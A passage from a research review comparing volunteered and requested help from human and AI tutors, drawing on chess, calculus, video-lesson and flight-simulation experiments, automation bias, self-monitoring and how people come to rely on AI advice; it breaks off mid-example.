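| Students near the cutoff | Growth in autumn, software only | Growth in spring, with tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive tutoring | 1.19 times the norm | 2.18 times the norm |
| Reactive tutoring | 1.46 times the norm | 1.70 times the norm |

The proactive group's growth rose by 0.75 more than the reactive group's, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.065). Autumn and spring growth also both depend on the same winter test. If the proactive group happened to do badly that day, its autumn growth would look too low and its spring growth too high.

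At the cutoff, proactive tutoring had no detectable advantage, and the estimate slightly favoured reactive tutoring (*p* = 0.579). The advantage of proactive tutoring appeared to grow for students further below the median, as one would expect if weaker students are worse at asking for help, but this pattern was not statistically significant either (*p* = 0.247). No student well below the median had reactive tutoring, so the researchers had to guess how such students would have done by extending the trend from stronger ones. Across the whole school, however, the reactive group's gain in skills mastered in the practice software was larger by about 2.6 skills.

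Proactive tutors also had more time for each student. They looked after about four students each, which allowed about seven and a half minutes per student in a session, compared with one to three minutes in the reactive group. Gurung and colleagues had no records of the video sessions, so they couldn't tell how often students in the reactive group asked for help or what the tutors did when they visited. The study gives schools some reason to send tutors to weaker students, but it can't separate the effect of an unrequested visit from the effect of a longer one.

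### Whether people can learn to ask

People who always receive help without asking may never learn to ask for it. In the 2019 Deep Thought experiment, students who received unsolicited hints requested an average of six hints during training, compared with 14 in the control group. When they did ask, they had already worked on the step for a median of 44 seconds, compared with 21 in the control group. They may have been losing the habit of asking, or they may have needed less help and become more willing to try first.

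The researchers also report that help avoidance fell from 26.6% of steps to 12.5%, but this is weak evidence that students' habits changed. They counted a step as avoidance if it was unproductive and the student had neither requested nor received a hint, so every unsolicited hint removes a step from the count, even if the student is no more likely to ask than before. In the earlier work on how hints appear, Maniktala and colleagues say plainly that they are trying to get help to students, not to improve how students seek it.

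Hints do seem to help more when students ask for them. Razzaq and Heffernan had eighth-graders study one algebra topic with hints on request and another with hints that appeared after every error. Scores rose by 14 percentage points with requested hints and by 4 with automatic ones. Students who requested many hints accounted for most of the difference. Those who requested few did about equally well either way, although they are the students automatic hints should have helped. The experiment took a single class period and the automatic hints were new to the students, so it is weak evidence about what would happen over a term.

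Aleven's group tried to teach help-seeking directly. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, describes their Help Tutor, which was based on a 57-rule model of good and bad help-seeking. It gave students feedback on how they used hints as well as on their geometry. Students' help-seeking improved, but they learned no more geometry than before.

One explanation is that students already know how to use help well and choose not to. In a passage quoted on LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* page, Roll and colleagues compare this to preferring a small reward now, the correct answer, over the larger but later benefit of working for it. If so, better incentives should change behaviour, but in Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment, feedback led people to request fewer full answers and extra points did not. This suggests that people can learn to ask for less, but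 it doesn't show that someone who never asks can learn to start.

Researchers could test the objection directly by stopping the unsolicited hints after training, keeping the help button and counting how often struggling students press it. Deep Thought's final tests could not measure this because students had neither the hints nor the button.

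## Experiments comparing volunteered help with help on request

An assistant may or may not volunteer help, and its user may or may not be able to ask for it, which gives four arrangements.

| | User cannot ask | User can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stays silent | No AI help | Requested help only |
| Assistant volunteers help | Volunteered help only | Both |

The obvious experiment would compare people who get only volunteered help with people who get only the help they request. Razzaq and Heffernan's algebra study came close to this, but it lasted a single class period. The main recent experiments with AI give everyone one kind of help and add the other kind for some. In a 12-week chess experiment, all students got volunteered help and some also got a button for requesting more, so it can test whether the button harms people who already get volunteered help. In two 2026 experiments,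 one with an instructional video and one with calculus on paper, everyone could ask for help and the AI also volunteered it to some, so they can test whether volunteered help benefits people who can already ask.

### A help button in chess training

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported the chess experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (October 2025). They recruited 216 chess club members. All had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026). Their coaches invited them and reminded them to practise, and the researchers paid each player $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

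For 12 weeks, the students trained at home on a custom app in addition to their usual coaching. They played against a chess engine that the researchers had matched to their level. The project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the help each group received.

| Help | Group without the button | Group with the button |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that the current position contains an important opportunity | Yes | Yes |
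| Feedback after the move, confirming the best move or revealing and explaining the one the student missed | Yes | Yes |
| The best move, with an explanation and a suggested continuation, before the student moves | No | On request |

After the training, the group without the button had improved its performance by 64% and the group with it by 30%. Both groups got the automatic help, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding solution reveals on request and doesn't show that automatic help works better than help on demand.

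Both groups also saw solutions they had not asked for, because the app revealed the best move after a student missed it at one of the important positions. The button let students see the best move before committing to their own, so they could skip the search. The students who improved by 64% also saw many best moves, but only after trying to find them. This fits the idea that people build skill through attempts, and it suggests that an unsolicited solution may do little damage if it comes after an attempt. The researchers did not test that separately, since both groups received the feedback.

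Students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the twelfth, according to *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers. By then they were asking for a move every three or four turns. At first they played better in training games than the other group, as expected, since they could copy the engine's choices. But the students without the button kept improving and eventually caught up, so the training games in the last weeks did not show the gap in unaided performance.

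Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap between the groups remained when the researchers retested them weeks after the training ended. Most experiments on AI and skill tested people within minutes or days, so this result is some of the best evidence that access to AI solutions can leave people with less skill than they would otherwise have had.

### Why the button did harm

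The students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games than the others, and many said that pressing the button made them feel less accomplished and made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so by this rough calculation lost practice accounts for about 15 of the 34 points between the groups. The rest would have to come from learning less in each game.

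INSEAD Knowledge attributes the loss to requests in positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Requests in very easy or very difficult positions made little difference. One would expect this pattern if the button did harm by cutting short productive struggle, because students lose no useful practice when they ask for a move they would have found instantly or would not have found at all. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap, however, because students chose when to press the button.

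People may also be poor judges of when feedback will help them. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform and found that players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Players played better after feedback on failures and worse after feedback on successes. The training app gave students feedback on their missed moves whether they wanted it or not.

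More motivated students, measured by how many hours a week they had spent on chess before the experiment, lost less from having the button, but they still lost something. Skill did not protect students, since beginners and advanced players both overused the button.

The students knew they were asking too often. In an interview after the training, one said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked about future training, 40% of the students who had had the button chose "no tips", more than chose any other option. Glessmer thinks they wanted to avoid the temptation. That seems plausible, but "no tips" would presumably remove the alerts too, so some of them may just have wanted to play without comments from a computer.

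### What the chess result leaves open about alerts

INSEAD Knowledge recommends alerts to engage learners without encouraging over-reliance. The experiment is compatible with that advice but doesn't test it, because every participant received alerts. The students' 64% improvement might have come from the alerts, the feedback after each important move, or playing a lot of chess against an opponent at the right level. They might even have improved more without alerts, because they would have had to work out for themselves which positions deserved extra thought.

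The researchers did compare both groups with players who had not joined the study and had no access to the app. Both groups learned more than these non-participants. But the non-participants were outside the randomised experiment, and players who turn down 12 weeks of extra training may be less keen than those who accept it. The non-participants also missed the practice games, quizzes and payments, as well as the alerts. To measure what alerts add, the researchers would have needed a group that played the same games on the same app with the alerts switched off.

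### A mentor that speaks first

Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues (2026) tested volunteered help more directly in *Should AI Ask First*. They had 81 people watch a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, with an AI mentor available. The mentor responded only to requests for help in one group, but also started conversations in the other.

*Should AI Ask First* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, explains that the mentor sent short prompts at natural breaks in the video, such as the start of a new chapter. It adapted them to the person's score on a test before the video and to their behaviour while watching. If someone paused or rewound, the mentor could bring up that part of the video later. It also waited for a while after any exchange so that people did not get one prompt right after another.

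People talked more to the proactive mentor, averaging 10.5 messages against 2.9 in the group that had to ask for help. In the proactive group, 8.1% (about three of 37) never interacted with the mentor, compared with 31.8% (about 14 of 44) in the other group. Some of this increase is almost automatic, since people tend to reply when prompted. But people in the proactive group also discussed more topics, attempted more answers and strayed off topic less often, while those who had to start the conversation tended to ask isolated questions or request a summary.

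None of this led to a detectable improvement in learning. Both groups did better on a test after the video than before it, and the small difference between them favoured the people who had to ask, though chance could explain it. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a lot to expect from a few prompts during a 14-minute video. The prompts could still have modestly helped or harmed learning.

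The mentor also had less information than an assistant that monitors a spreadsheet. It could track where people were in the video and whether they had rewound, but watching a video produces no work to check for errors. People might have let the video run on whether or not they had understood a chapter. The prompts were therefore more like a teacher pausing to ask the class a question than a message about a wrong formula.

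Otmani and colleagues compared two whole policies, so the result also combines the effects of who started the conversation, how much people talked and what the prompts contained. People who had to ask for help reported more choice and control. If learners value these, having less of them is a drawback of the proactive mentor, even if the mentor does no harm to learning.

### A tutor that watches the page

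In October 2026, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, reported an experiment much closer to an assistant that watches someone work. Their 117 participants solved calculus problems with pen and paper while a phone, propped above the page, filmed what they wrote. A laptop showed the problems and a chat window for an AI tutor based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the tutor:

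- The text tutor answered questions but could not see the page.
- The on-request camera tutor also answered only when asked, but received the current view of the page with each question.
- The proactive camera tutor answered questions in the same way, and also monitored the page between questions and could start a conversation.

The comparison between the two camera tutors is close to a decisive experiment. Both groups used the same model with the same view of their work, so any difference between them should come from the tutor watching between questions and the extra messages it sent as a result. The comparison between the text tutor and the on-request camera tutor isolates the value of letting the tutor see the page. The study had no group without AI.

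The participants were adults in the United States who had studied calculus, half of them more than three years earlier. They took a 12-minute test without AI, worked with the tutor for 35 minutes, and then took another 12-minute test without AI. The problems were about related rates, which involve working out how fast one quantity changes from how fast another does. For example, if a rectangle has a fixed area of 12, so that *lw* = 12, and its length *l* grows at a known rate, how fast does its width *w* shrink?

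### When the tutor spoke

The proactive tutor analysed the page about every seven seconds. Each time, it compared the latest image with earlier ones, took account of the conversation so far, and chose one of three actions.

| Action | When the tutor chose it | What the learner received |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The page showed a clear error that would affect the solution | What was wrong, why it mattered and one hint for fixing it |
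| Support | A valid approach had been stuck at the same step for about two minutes | A hint connecting the work so far to the next step |
| Wait | Anything else | Nothing |

Kotalwar and colleagues call this a repair-first policy, because the tutor could offer a repair after a single look at the page but could respond to a stalled solution only if the stall persisted. The tutor also stayed silent for 45 seconds after any message from either side. It did not treat a pause in writing as a sign of trouble, since a person who has stopped writing may be thinking.

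In the rectangle problem, a learner might differentiate *lw* = 12 by multiplying the two rates of change and writing *l′w′* = 0. The correct equation is *l′w* + *lw′* = 0, because each side's rate has to be multiplied by the other side's length. When one participant left out part of this equation, the tutor pointed out that a term was missing a factor and described the rule for finding it, but left the participant to write the correction. In this report's terms, that message combines an alert with a hint. The tutor had instructions not to supply the corrected expression, but about half of its volunteered messages contained some mathematics that the learner could use directly, such as a formula.

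The proactive tutor completed 5,047 analyses across 40 people and produced no message after 96% of them. It produced 187 messages, but the software withheld 20 because the learner had just written to the tutor. Of the 167 messages delivered, 157 were repairs and 10 supported a stalled solution. Eight people received no messages.

The proactive group got little volunteered help, an average of about four messages per person in 35 minutes, alongside about 16 replies to their own questions. Participants in all three groups seldom asked where or why their work was wrong, but the volunteered messages supplied some of this feedback. On average, 41% of the messages a person received from the proactive tutor identified a specific mistake, compared with 22% from the on-request camera tutor and 20% from the text tutor. The volunteered messages accounted for the whole difference.

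Six of the 40 people with the proactive tutor never asked it for anything, but five of those six got volunteered messages and would otherwise have received no help. In the group with the on-request camera tutor, three of the 37 never asked, so they got no help from it. The numbers are too small to show whether the volunteered messages helped those five people learn more.

### Scores with and without volunteered help

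The tests had nine questions. The three groups' scores on the first test differed slightly, so Kotalwar and colleagues also calculated adjusted scores, which estimate how each group would have done on the second test if their first scores had been equal.

| Tutor | People | First test | Second test | Adjusted second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, on request | 40 | 2.98 | 4.40 | 4.68 |
| Camera, on request | 37 | 3.70 | 4.49 | 4.22 |
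| Camera, proactive | 40 | 3.38 | 4.90 | 4.88 |

Every group improved, but chance could easily account for the differences between the adjusted scores (*p* = .310). The proactive tutor's advantage over the on-request camera tutor was about two thirds of a point, and the true difference could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about one and a half points. Its advantage over the text tutor was only 0.2 points. The larger gap is therefore due in large part to the on-request camera group's low score, and there is no obvious reason why people should learn less from a tutor that can see their work. Perhaps describing a problem in words helps people think it through, but the difference between the camera and text groups could also be due to chance.

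The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least about 1.3 points. The average participant gained just under 1.3 points between the two tests, from 35 minutes of practice and all the help combined, so four extra messages would have had to roughly double the gain. The result rules out a very large effect of volunteered help in a single session, but is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or a small loss. Because no group practised without a tutor, the improvement in all three groups may have come largely from practice.

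Beginners may have benefited more from the proactive tutor. Its estimated advantage over the on-request camera tutor was 1.08 points among people who scored one out of nine on the first test, compared with 0.20 among people who scored six. Among those who scored six, the text tutor did better than the proactive one by an estimated 0.61 points. The researchers decided to look for this pattern after seeing the results, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = .201). They present it as a hypothesis and estimate that they would need about 330 participants to test it properly.

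Other studies give the hypothesis some support. In Gurung and colleagues' school study, the advantage of proactive human tutors also seemed larger among weaker students, although that pattern was no more conclusive. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a five-week physics trial with 121 high-school students, in which compulsory AI hints raised the achievement of weak students by 0.67 standard deviations. Strong students' achievement did not rise significantly, and their self-regulated learning, meaning how well they manage their own studying, fell by 0.48 standard deviations. Because the hints were compulsory, the trial is relevant to automatic delivery, even though the AI was not watching the students work. If the pattern is real, the same volunteered message could help one person and make another less independent, and an average across both would hide the difference.

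### What the calculus learners wanted

The people who received volunteered messages mostly liked them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.5 to the statement that the proactive help supported their progress and 2.5 to the statement that it interrupted their work. They felt about as much in control of which step to try next as people in the other groups did, whereas the proactive mentor in the video experiment reduced people's sense of control. Kotalwar and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted the messages because there were few of them and they responded to actual errors. The researchers did not vary either feature, so they can't tell which mattered.

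Participants also described in their own words what they had wanted from the tutor. Of the 117, 23 said that asking for help was itself work, and one said they would not have known how to phrase a question that would get a useful answer. Another, who had the proactive tutor, was glad it had stepped in "because I didn't realize the first one I did something wrong". The treasurer with the wrong formula had not noticed the mistake either.

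Twenty people wished that the tutor would step in without being asked. Twelve of them already had the proactive tutor, and 11 of those 12 had received volunteered messages (a median of six each) and still wanted more. Several of the 20 also wanted limits, including one who wanted the tutor to point out only mistakes unprompted and not suggest the next step. Across all three groups, 16 people wanted to keep doing the steps themselves, and 21 wanted more concrete steps from the tutor.

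It would be a mistake to design an assistant based on these preferences alone. The chess students kept pressing a button they believed was bad for them, so what people choose in the moment can differ from what helps them learn. Six of the 77 people with a camera tutor worried about relying on it too much, and one admitted that he or she could probably have remembered some of the methods without help. Nobody with the text tutor raised this concern, which may mean that help becomes more tempting as it becomes easier to get.

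The participants were also unusually patient. Of the 169 people who entered the study, 52 gave up while setting up the camera, and another 74 had already declined after reading what equipment they would need. Those who remained had agreed to be filmed and knew in advance what their tutor could do. People who find it intrusive for an assistant to watch them would probably have left before they could rate it.

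### A trial in which freer access worked better

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, a paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that students learned more when they could get AI help at will. They had expected students to learn less, which is also what the chess result might suggest. None of the students received volunteered help, so the experiment concerns only how freely people should be able to ask for help.

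In a laboratory experiment in Berlin, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone for the first ten minutes. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

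Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with no tutor. Students who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance. The difference of 0.21 between the two tutor groups is also fairly uncertain (*p* = 0.066), although the researchers call it significant in the paper's abstract. Even so, the trial does not support their original prediction that making students read first would help them.

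The students with unrestricted access to the tutor still did their own reading. They read for 5.7 minutes on average before asking anything, then asked more as the session went on. Those who had to wait asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available, then fewer. Both groups asked about the same number of questions (6.1 and 7.0), so the amount of help doesn't explain the difference in scores. Fischer and colleagues think that students with unrestricted access could clear up confusion when it arose, while the others had to read on without understanding and save their questions for later.

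### Why the chess and Berlin results differ

The two experiments offered different kinds of help. The chess button revealed the best move, and choosing moves was the skill the researchers later tested. The Berlin tutor could explain the textbook, but the students had not seen the test questions, so they could not ask it for the answers and still had to understand and remember what it told them. This is probably the most important difference between the two experiments, and it fits the results of others, in which people who copied answers to fraction problems or had AI write all their code did badly afterwards.

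Students in Berlin also could not finish early, so they could only spend any time the tutor saved them on reading or asking more questions. The chess students trained at home, and those with the button played fewer games. When Contractor and Reyes made participants stay for a fixed time, AI help improved learning too.

A third possibility is that 25 minutes is too short for over-reliance to develop. The chess students more than doubled their requests over 12 weeks, and a trial that ended after their first session would have missed most of that increase. A much longer university trial also supports this explanation. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates, some of whom had access to an AI tutor built into their course. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final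 grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. They compared access with no access, so they did not directly test the effect of making students wait, but their results suggest that a tutor can displace other study over a whole term.

The groups with less access also differed between the two experiments. Chess students without the button still got alerts and explanations, while Berlin students in the restricted group had only the textbook for the first ten minutes. Restricting requests may do less harm, or more good, when the system volunteers useful help instead. Neither experiment tests this, but it matters for proactive assistants, which could reduce both users' need to ask for help and their opportunity to do so.

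Hamsa Bastani, one of the chess researchers, suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. The Berlin trial is a reason to test such delays before adopting them, although waiting 30 seconds after asking is very different from losing the tutor for ten minutes. Researchers could learn more by repeating the chess experiment with an additional group whose button gave a hint about the position instead of the best move. If those students improved about as much as students with no button, the harm would come from revealing the solution. If they also fell behind, being able to ask at any moment would itself be a problem, even when the hint left them work to do.

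## Effects on self-monitoring

The chess and calculus experiments tested how well people solved problems they were given, not whether they could spot problems themselves. The evidence on self-monitoring comes from flight simulation, a voice assistant, school physics, essay writing and logic tests. Some of these studies measured what people noticed or did, while others only asked people to describe their own habits.

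### Monitoring and control

The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into monitoring and control. Monitoring is noticing how the work is going, and control is changing what one does as a result. A treasurer who thinks a total looks low is monitoring, and if she then rereads the formula or asks a friend to look at it, she is exercising control. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI, treats deciding to hand a task to AI as a form of control, along with turning to a human expert or persisting alone. These decisions depend on monitoring, since people rarely recheck a formula they don't doubt.

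The alert "Check cell B14" does the monitoring for the treasurer and leaves the control to her. After a year of such alerts, she might have had plenty of practice at correcting ranges but little at noticing when one could be wrong. A reminder such as "Before you use these totals, check that each one covers every month" doesn't indicate whether this sheet contains an error, so she still has to look. If the reminder appears with every sheet, she may pick up the habit and keep it when the reminders stop, or she may learn to check only when reminded.

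Help can also remove the signs that prompt people to check their work. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this effect in heavy AI users, for whom instant, fluent answers hide the difficulty that would normally make them stop and think. A treasurer whose assistant repairs each formula as she types it never sees the odd total that would have made her suspect a mistake.

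### Errors of omission and commission

Research on automation distinguishes two mistakes people make with computerised aids. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error by following a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contradictory information. For example, a treasurer checking a spreadsheet makes an omission error if she overlooks a faulty cell because she assumes the assistant would have flagged any fault. She makes a commission error if she changes a correct formula because the assistant told her to.

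Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid in a simple flight simulation. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, eighty students each completed eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had the aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

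| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 35% | About 100% |
| All events | 100 | 89% | 84% |

When the aid stayed silent, the students who had it missed 41% of events, while those without it missed 3%. (Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in one passage, but its averages give 59%, which matches the 41% miss rate that Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports from the published paper.) The researchers counted any response to these events, even a wrong one, as noticing them, which may partly explain why the group without the aid did better on them than on the 88 others.

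The aid still improved the total score, because it was usually right. A correct prompt raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, while a failure lowered it by about 51 on average. If people relied just as much on a worse aid, it would stop improving the total score once it failed on about one event in five. This aid failed on only 12 of the 100 events, so the drop in attention was not visible in the total score, just as the trainee bookkeeper's loss of skill was not visible in her assisted score.

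The students did not seem to know that they were watching less, since those with the aid reported trying as hard as the others. On average they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They therefore expected it to miss nearly one event in five, but still failed to watch for those events. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility tended to miss more events.

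This experiment measured monitoring directly, but only while the aid was running. With the aid off, the students could presumably still have noticed a gauge in the red zone, so the result shows that they looked less, not that they had lost an ability. The colonoscopy study, despite its weaknesses, is closer to evidence of a lasting loss. The treasurer's task is also harder than watching a gauge, because she has to be able to recognise a wrong formula as well as look for one.

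Commission errors may also occur because people don't check other information. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges pointed to the other. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They showed no overall preference for the computer and usually followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong prompts because they did not check the gauges, rather than because they checked and chose to believe the computer. Her explanation may be incomplete, because a written scenario can't show whether busy people glance at a gauge without taking it in.

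### Prompts to check and reconsider

People may make these errors because they stop looking, so Skitka tested whether reminders to look would help. The study used the same simulator with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Showing half of them the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Working in pairs did not help either, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify each instruction. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.6 out of six, from 3.8 with ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

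One likely reason is that "Verify" appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it could not prompt anyone to check when the aid gave none. A reminder meant to prevent omission errors would have to appear whether or not the assistant had found anything, for example each time the treasurer finished a sheet. Skitka did not test such a reminder.

In a fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, some participants saw feedback after every exercise that included a cue to pay attention to their own understanding in the exercises ahead. The feedback seems to have helped people stop requesting full answers on one exercise after another. After requesting a full answer, participants without the feedback requested another on the next exercise 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with it.

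But the feedback did not detectably improve people's judgement of their own work. Participants predicted their score on the unaided test and rated their confidence in each answer. Neither the predictions nor the match between confidence and correctness differed clearly between the groups. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feedback changed control but had no measurable effect on monitoring. With only six test questions per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

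Unsolicited comments can also make people reconsider a choice. In *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!* (Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues, 2024), 30 people each ordered three meals through a voice assistant whose replies a researcher secretly selected. The assistant gave no feedback on the first meal. During one of the other two orders, it interrupted after a choice to say that the dish was high in cholesterol and ask whether the person wanted to change it. During the other, it waited until the end of the order to offer feedback, and mentioned a dish's high salt content only if the person accepted. The paper calls this "solicited" feedback, although the assistant raised the subject.

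People listened to the options again and reconsidered their choices more often with either unsolicited or offered feedback than with none, with no clear difference between the two kinds. The researchers also report that people deliberated longer after the unsolicited comment than after the offered one, but their figures don't support this. Compared with the meal without feedback, people paused before answering the question about reconsidering for about 0.7 seconds longer after the unsolicited comment and 0.6 seconds longer after the offered one.

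These behavioural measures show how people respond to a prompt, not whether they monitor themselves. The assistant had already picked out the unhealthy dish, and its question invited people to reconsider. The meal without feedback always came first, so growing familiarity with the task could explain some of the difference. To find out whether the comments had taught people to think about cholesterol, the researchers would have needed to have them order a meal again without any comment from the assistant.

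### What students reported about their own habits

People's accounts of how they check their work can be badly wrong. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that they checked carefully.

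The two physics experiments in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* used questionnaires to measure self-regulation. Both lasted five weeks at the same Chinese high school, and students received all the feedback on paper. Each experiment had a control group that got no feedback from the system.

| Experiment | What students received | Questionnaire scores compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
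| 121 students | Their earlier mistakes to redo after two and seven days, with AI hints and workbook answers | 0.48 standard deviations lower among the top third |
| 121 students | The same kind of review, with workbook answers but no AI hints | 0.97 lower among the top third |
| 266 students | AI help of a kind they chose: hints, explanations or extra problems | 0.27 lower overall, 0.38 lower among the bottom third |
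| 266 students | AI help on problems they marked, with the system choosing the kind | No clear change |

In the first experiment, strong students who got only workbook answers reported a decline twice as large as that of strong students who got AI hints, although the difference between the two groups could be chance. If the decline was real, it was probably caused by something the groups shared rather than by the AI hints, such as a system that decided which problems they should review and when. The researchers suggest that the recommendations may have interrupted study habits that already worked for these students.

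The experiment also gives little evidence that strong students are especially vulnerable. The top third contained only 41 students across the three groups. Weak students with AI hints also reported less self-regulation, by 0.31 standard deviations, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the strong and weak students' declines is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

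In the second experiment, strong students who could choose their help scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the physics exam, with no clear loss of autonomy. Weak students gained nothing on the exam, and their autonomy scores fell. In interviews, five of six students from the middle and bottom thirds admitted they had only glanced at the material or had not tried the problems. Self-reported autonomy fell when students requested help and chose its form, but not detectably when the system made more of the decisions. One would expect the opposite if unsolicited help were the main threat to autonomy.

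Neither experiment tested whether students noticed mistakes. In the first, they checked their own homework and reported their errors before the system did anything. In the second, they had to identify the problems they needed help with. The system took over decisions about what to review, which are part of control rather than monitoring, and left much of the monitoring to the students. A lower questionnaire score could also mean that students had begun to judge their habits more strictly, perhaps because they had seen what regular review involves.

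### Judging one's own performance

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) defines metacognitive laziness as depending on AI to plan and evaluate one's own learning, and engaging less in that work oneself. In its experiment, undergraduates wrote essays with different kinds of support. Those with ChatGPT showed fewer signs of evaluating their work and orienting themselves to the task than two groups with other support. The researchers inferred this from the students' recorded actions, so the result doesn't depend on self-reports. However, recorded actions can't capture a student silently judging a paragraph while reading it. The students also chose when to use ChatGPT, so the experiment didn't test unsolicited guidance.

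Researchers can also test self-monitoring by asking people how well they did and comparing the answer with their real score. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 American adults 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question before answering. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

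Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version of the research, which includes a second experiment. The researchers promised participants extra money for accurate estimates of their performance, but they still overestimated it. Most participants rarely consulted ChatGPT more than once per question, and they often pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

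It is less clear that using AI inflated people's view of their own ability. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many questions they could have solved without AI. The average guess was 11.6 both before and after they answered the 20 questions with ChatGPT. That guess was probably too high, since people in an earlier study got an average of 9.5 right on the same questions without AI, but the new participants never took the test without AI themselves.

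Most of the participants' error seems to have come from overestimating ChatGPT. They thought it would have got 17.7 questions right alone, but it averaged 13.7. Someone who believes the AI is nearly always right will naturally think the answers they accepted from it were right too. Their estimate of the joint score barely moved, from 16.0 before the test to 16.5 afterwards, which suggests they learned little from working through the questions. They got no feedback, so they would have had to notice for themselves when ChatGPT was wrong.

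An assistant that volunteers alerts could reduce or worsen such misjudgements. With each correct alert, the treasurer learns that she missed something, and after ten of them she might realise that her formulas are less reliable than she thought. Some of Kotalwar and colleagues' calculus learners valued being told what they had missed. But if the treasurer remembers only the finished accounts, which are nearly always right, she might conclude that her formulas are more reliable than they are.

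## How reliance on volunteered advice forms

A treasurer who misjudges her own formulas can't easily tell how much weight to give an assistant's comments on them. The most direct evidence on how people come to rely on volunteered advice is a laboratory study in which software offered unrequested help with general-knowledge questions, and older evidence comes from research on decision support.

### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

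Over-reliance makes the treasurer less accurate or makes her lose a skill she wants to keep, whereas dependence means that she can no longer do the accounts acceptably without the assistant, or no longer tries. Either can happen without the other. An experienced treasurer who accepts one wrong correction that she would normally have questioned has over-relied on the assistant, but she could still do the accounts alone. A newcomer who never learned to write formulas depends on it completely, but she isn't over-relying if its formulas are better than hers and she doesn't want to learn. A researcher can detect over-reliance by planting wrong tips and seeing who follows them, but has to switch the assistant off to detect dependence.

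The number of decisions a person relies on AI for also matters. In research on how AI can disempower people, Anthropic distinguishes someone who asks "should I send this now?" from someone who delegates every decision. Anthropic also lists reliance and dependency among the factors that can amplify other harms, such as a chatbot distorting a person's view of reality. A user who has to ask for advice extends her reliance one question at a time, but a proactive assistant determines how many of her decisions it comments on, so her reliance can spread without further requests.

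### What acceptance rates leave out

Developers can easily record how often users accept an assistant's suggestions, and a high rate looks like success. Suppose a trainee bookkeeper is assigning 100 invoices to budget categories, and an assistant volunteers a category for each before she chooses. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Trainee accepts | Trainee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
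| Right advice | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

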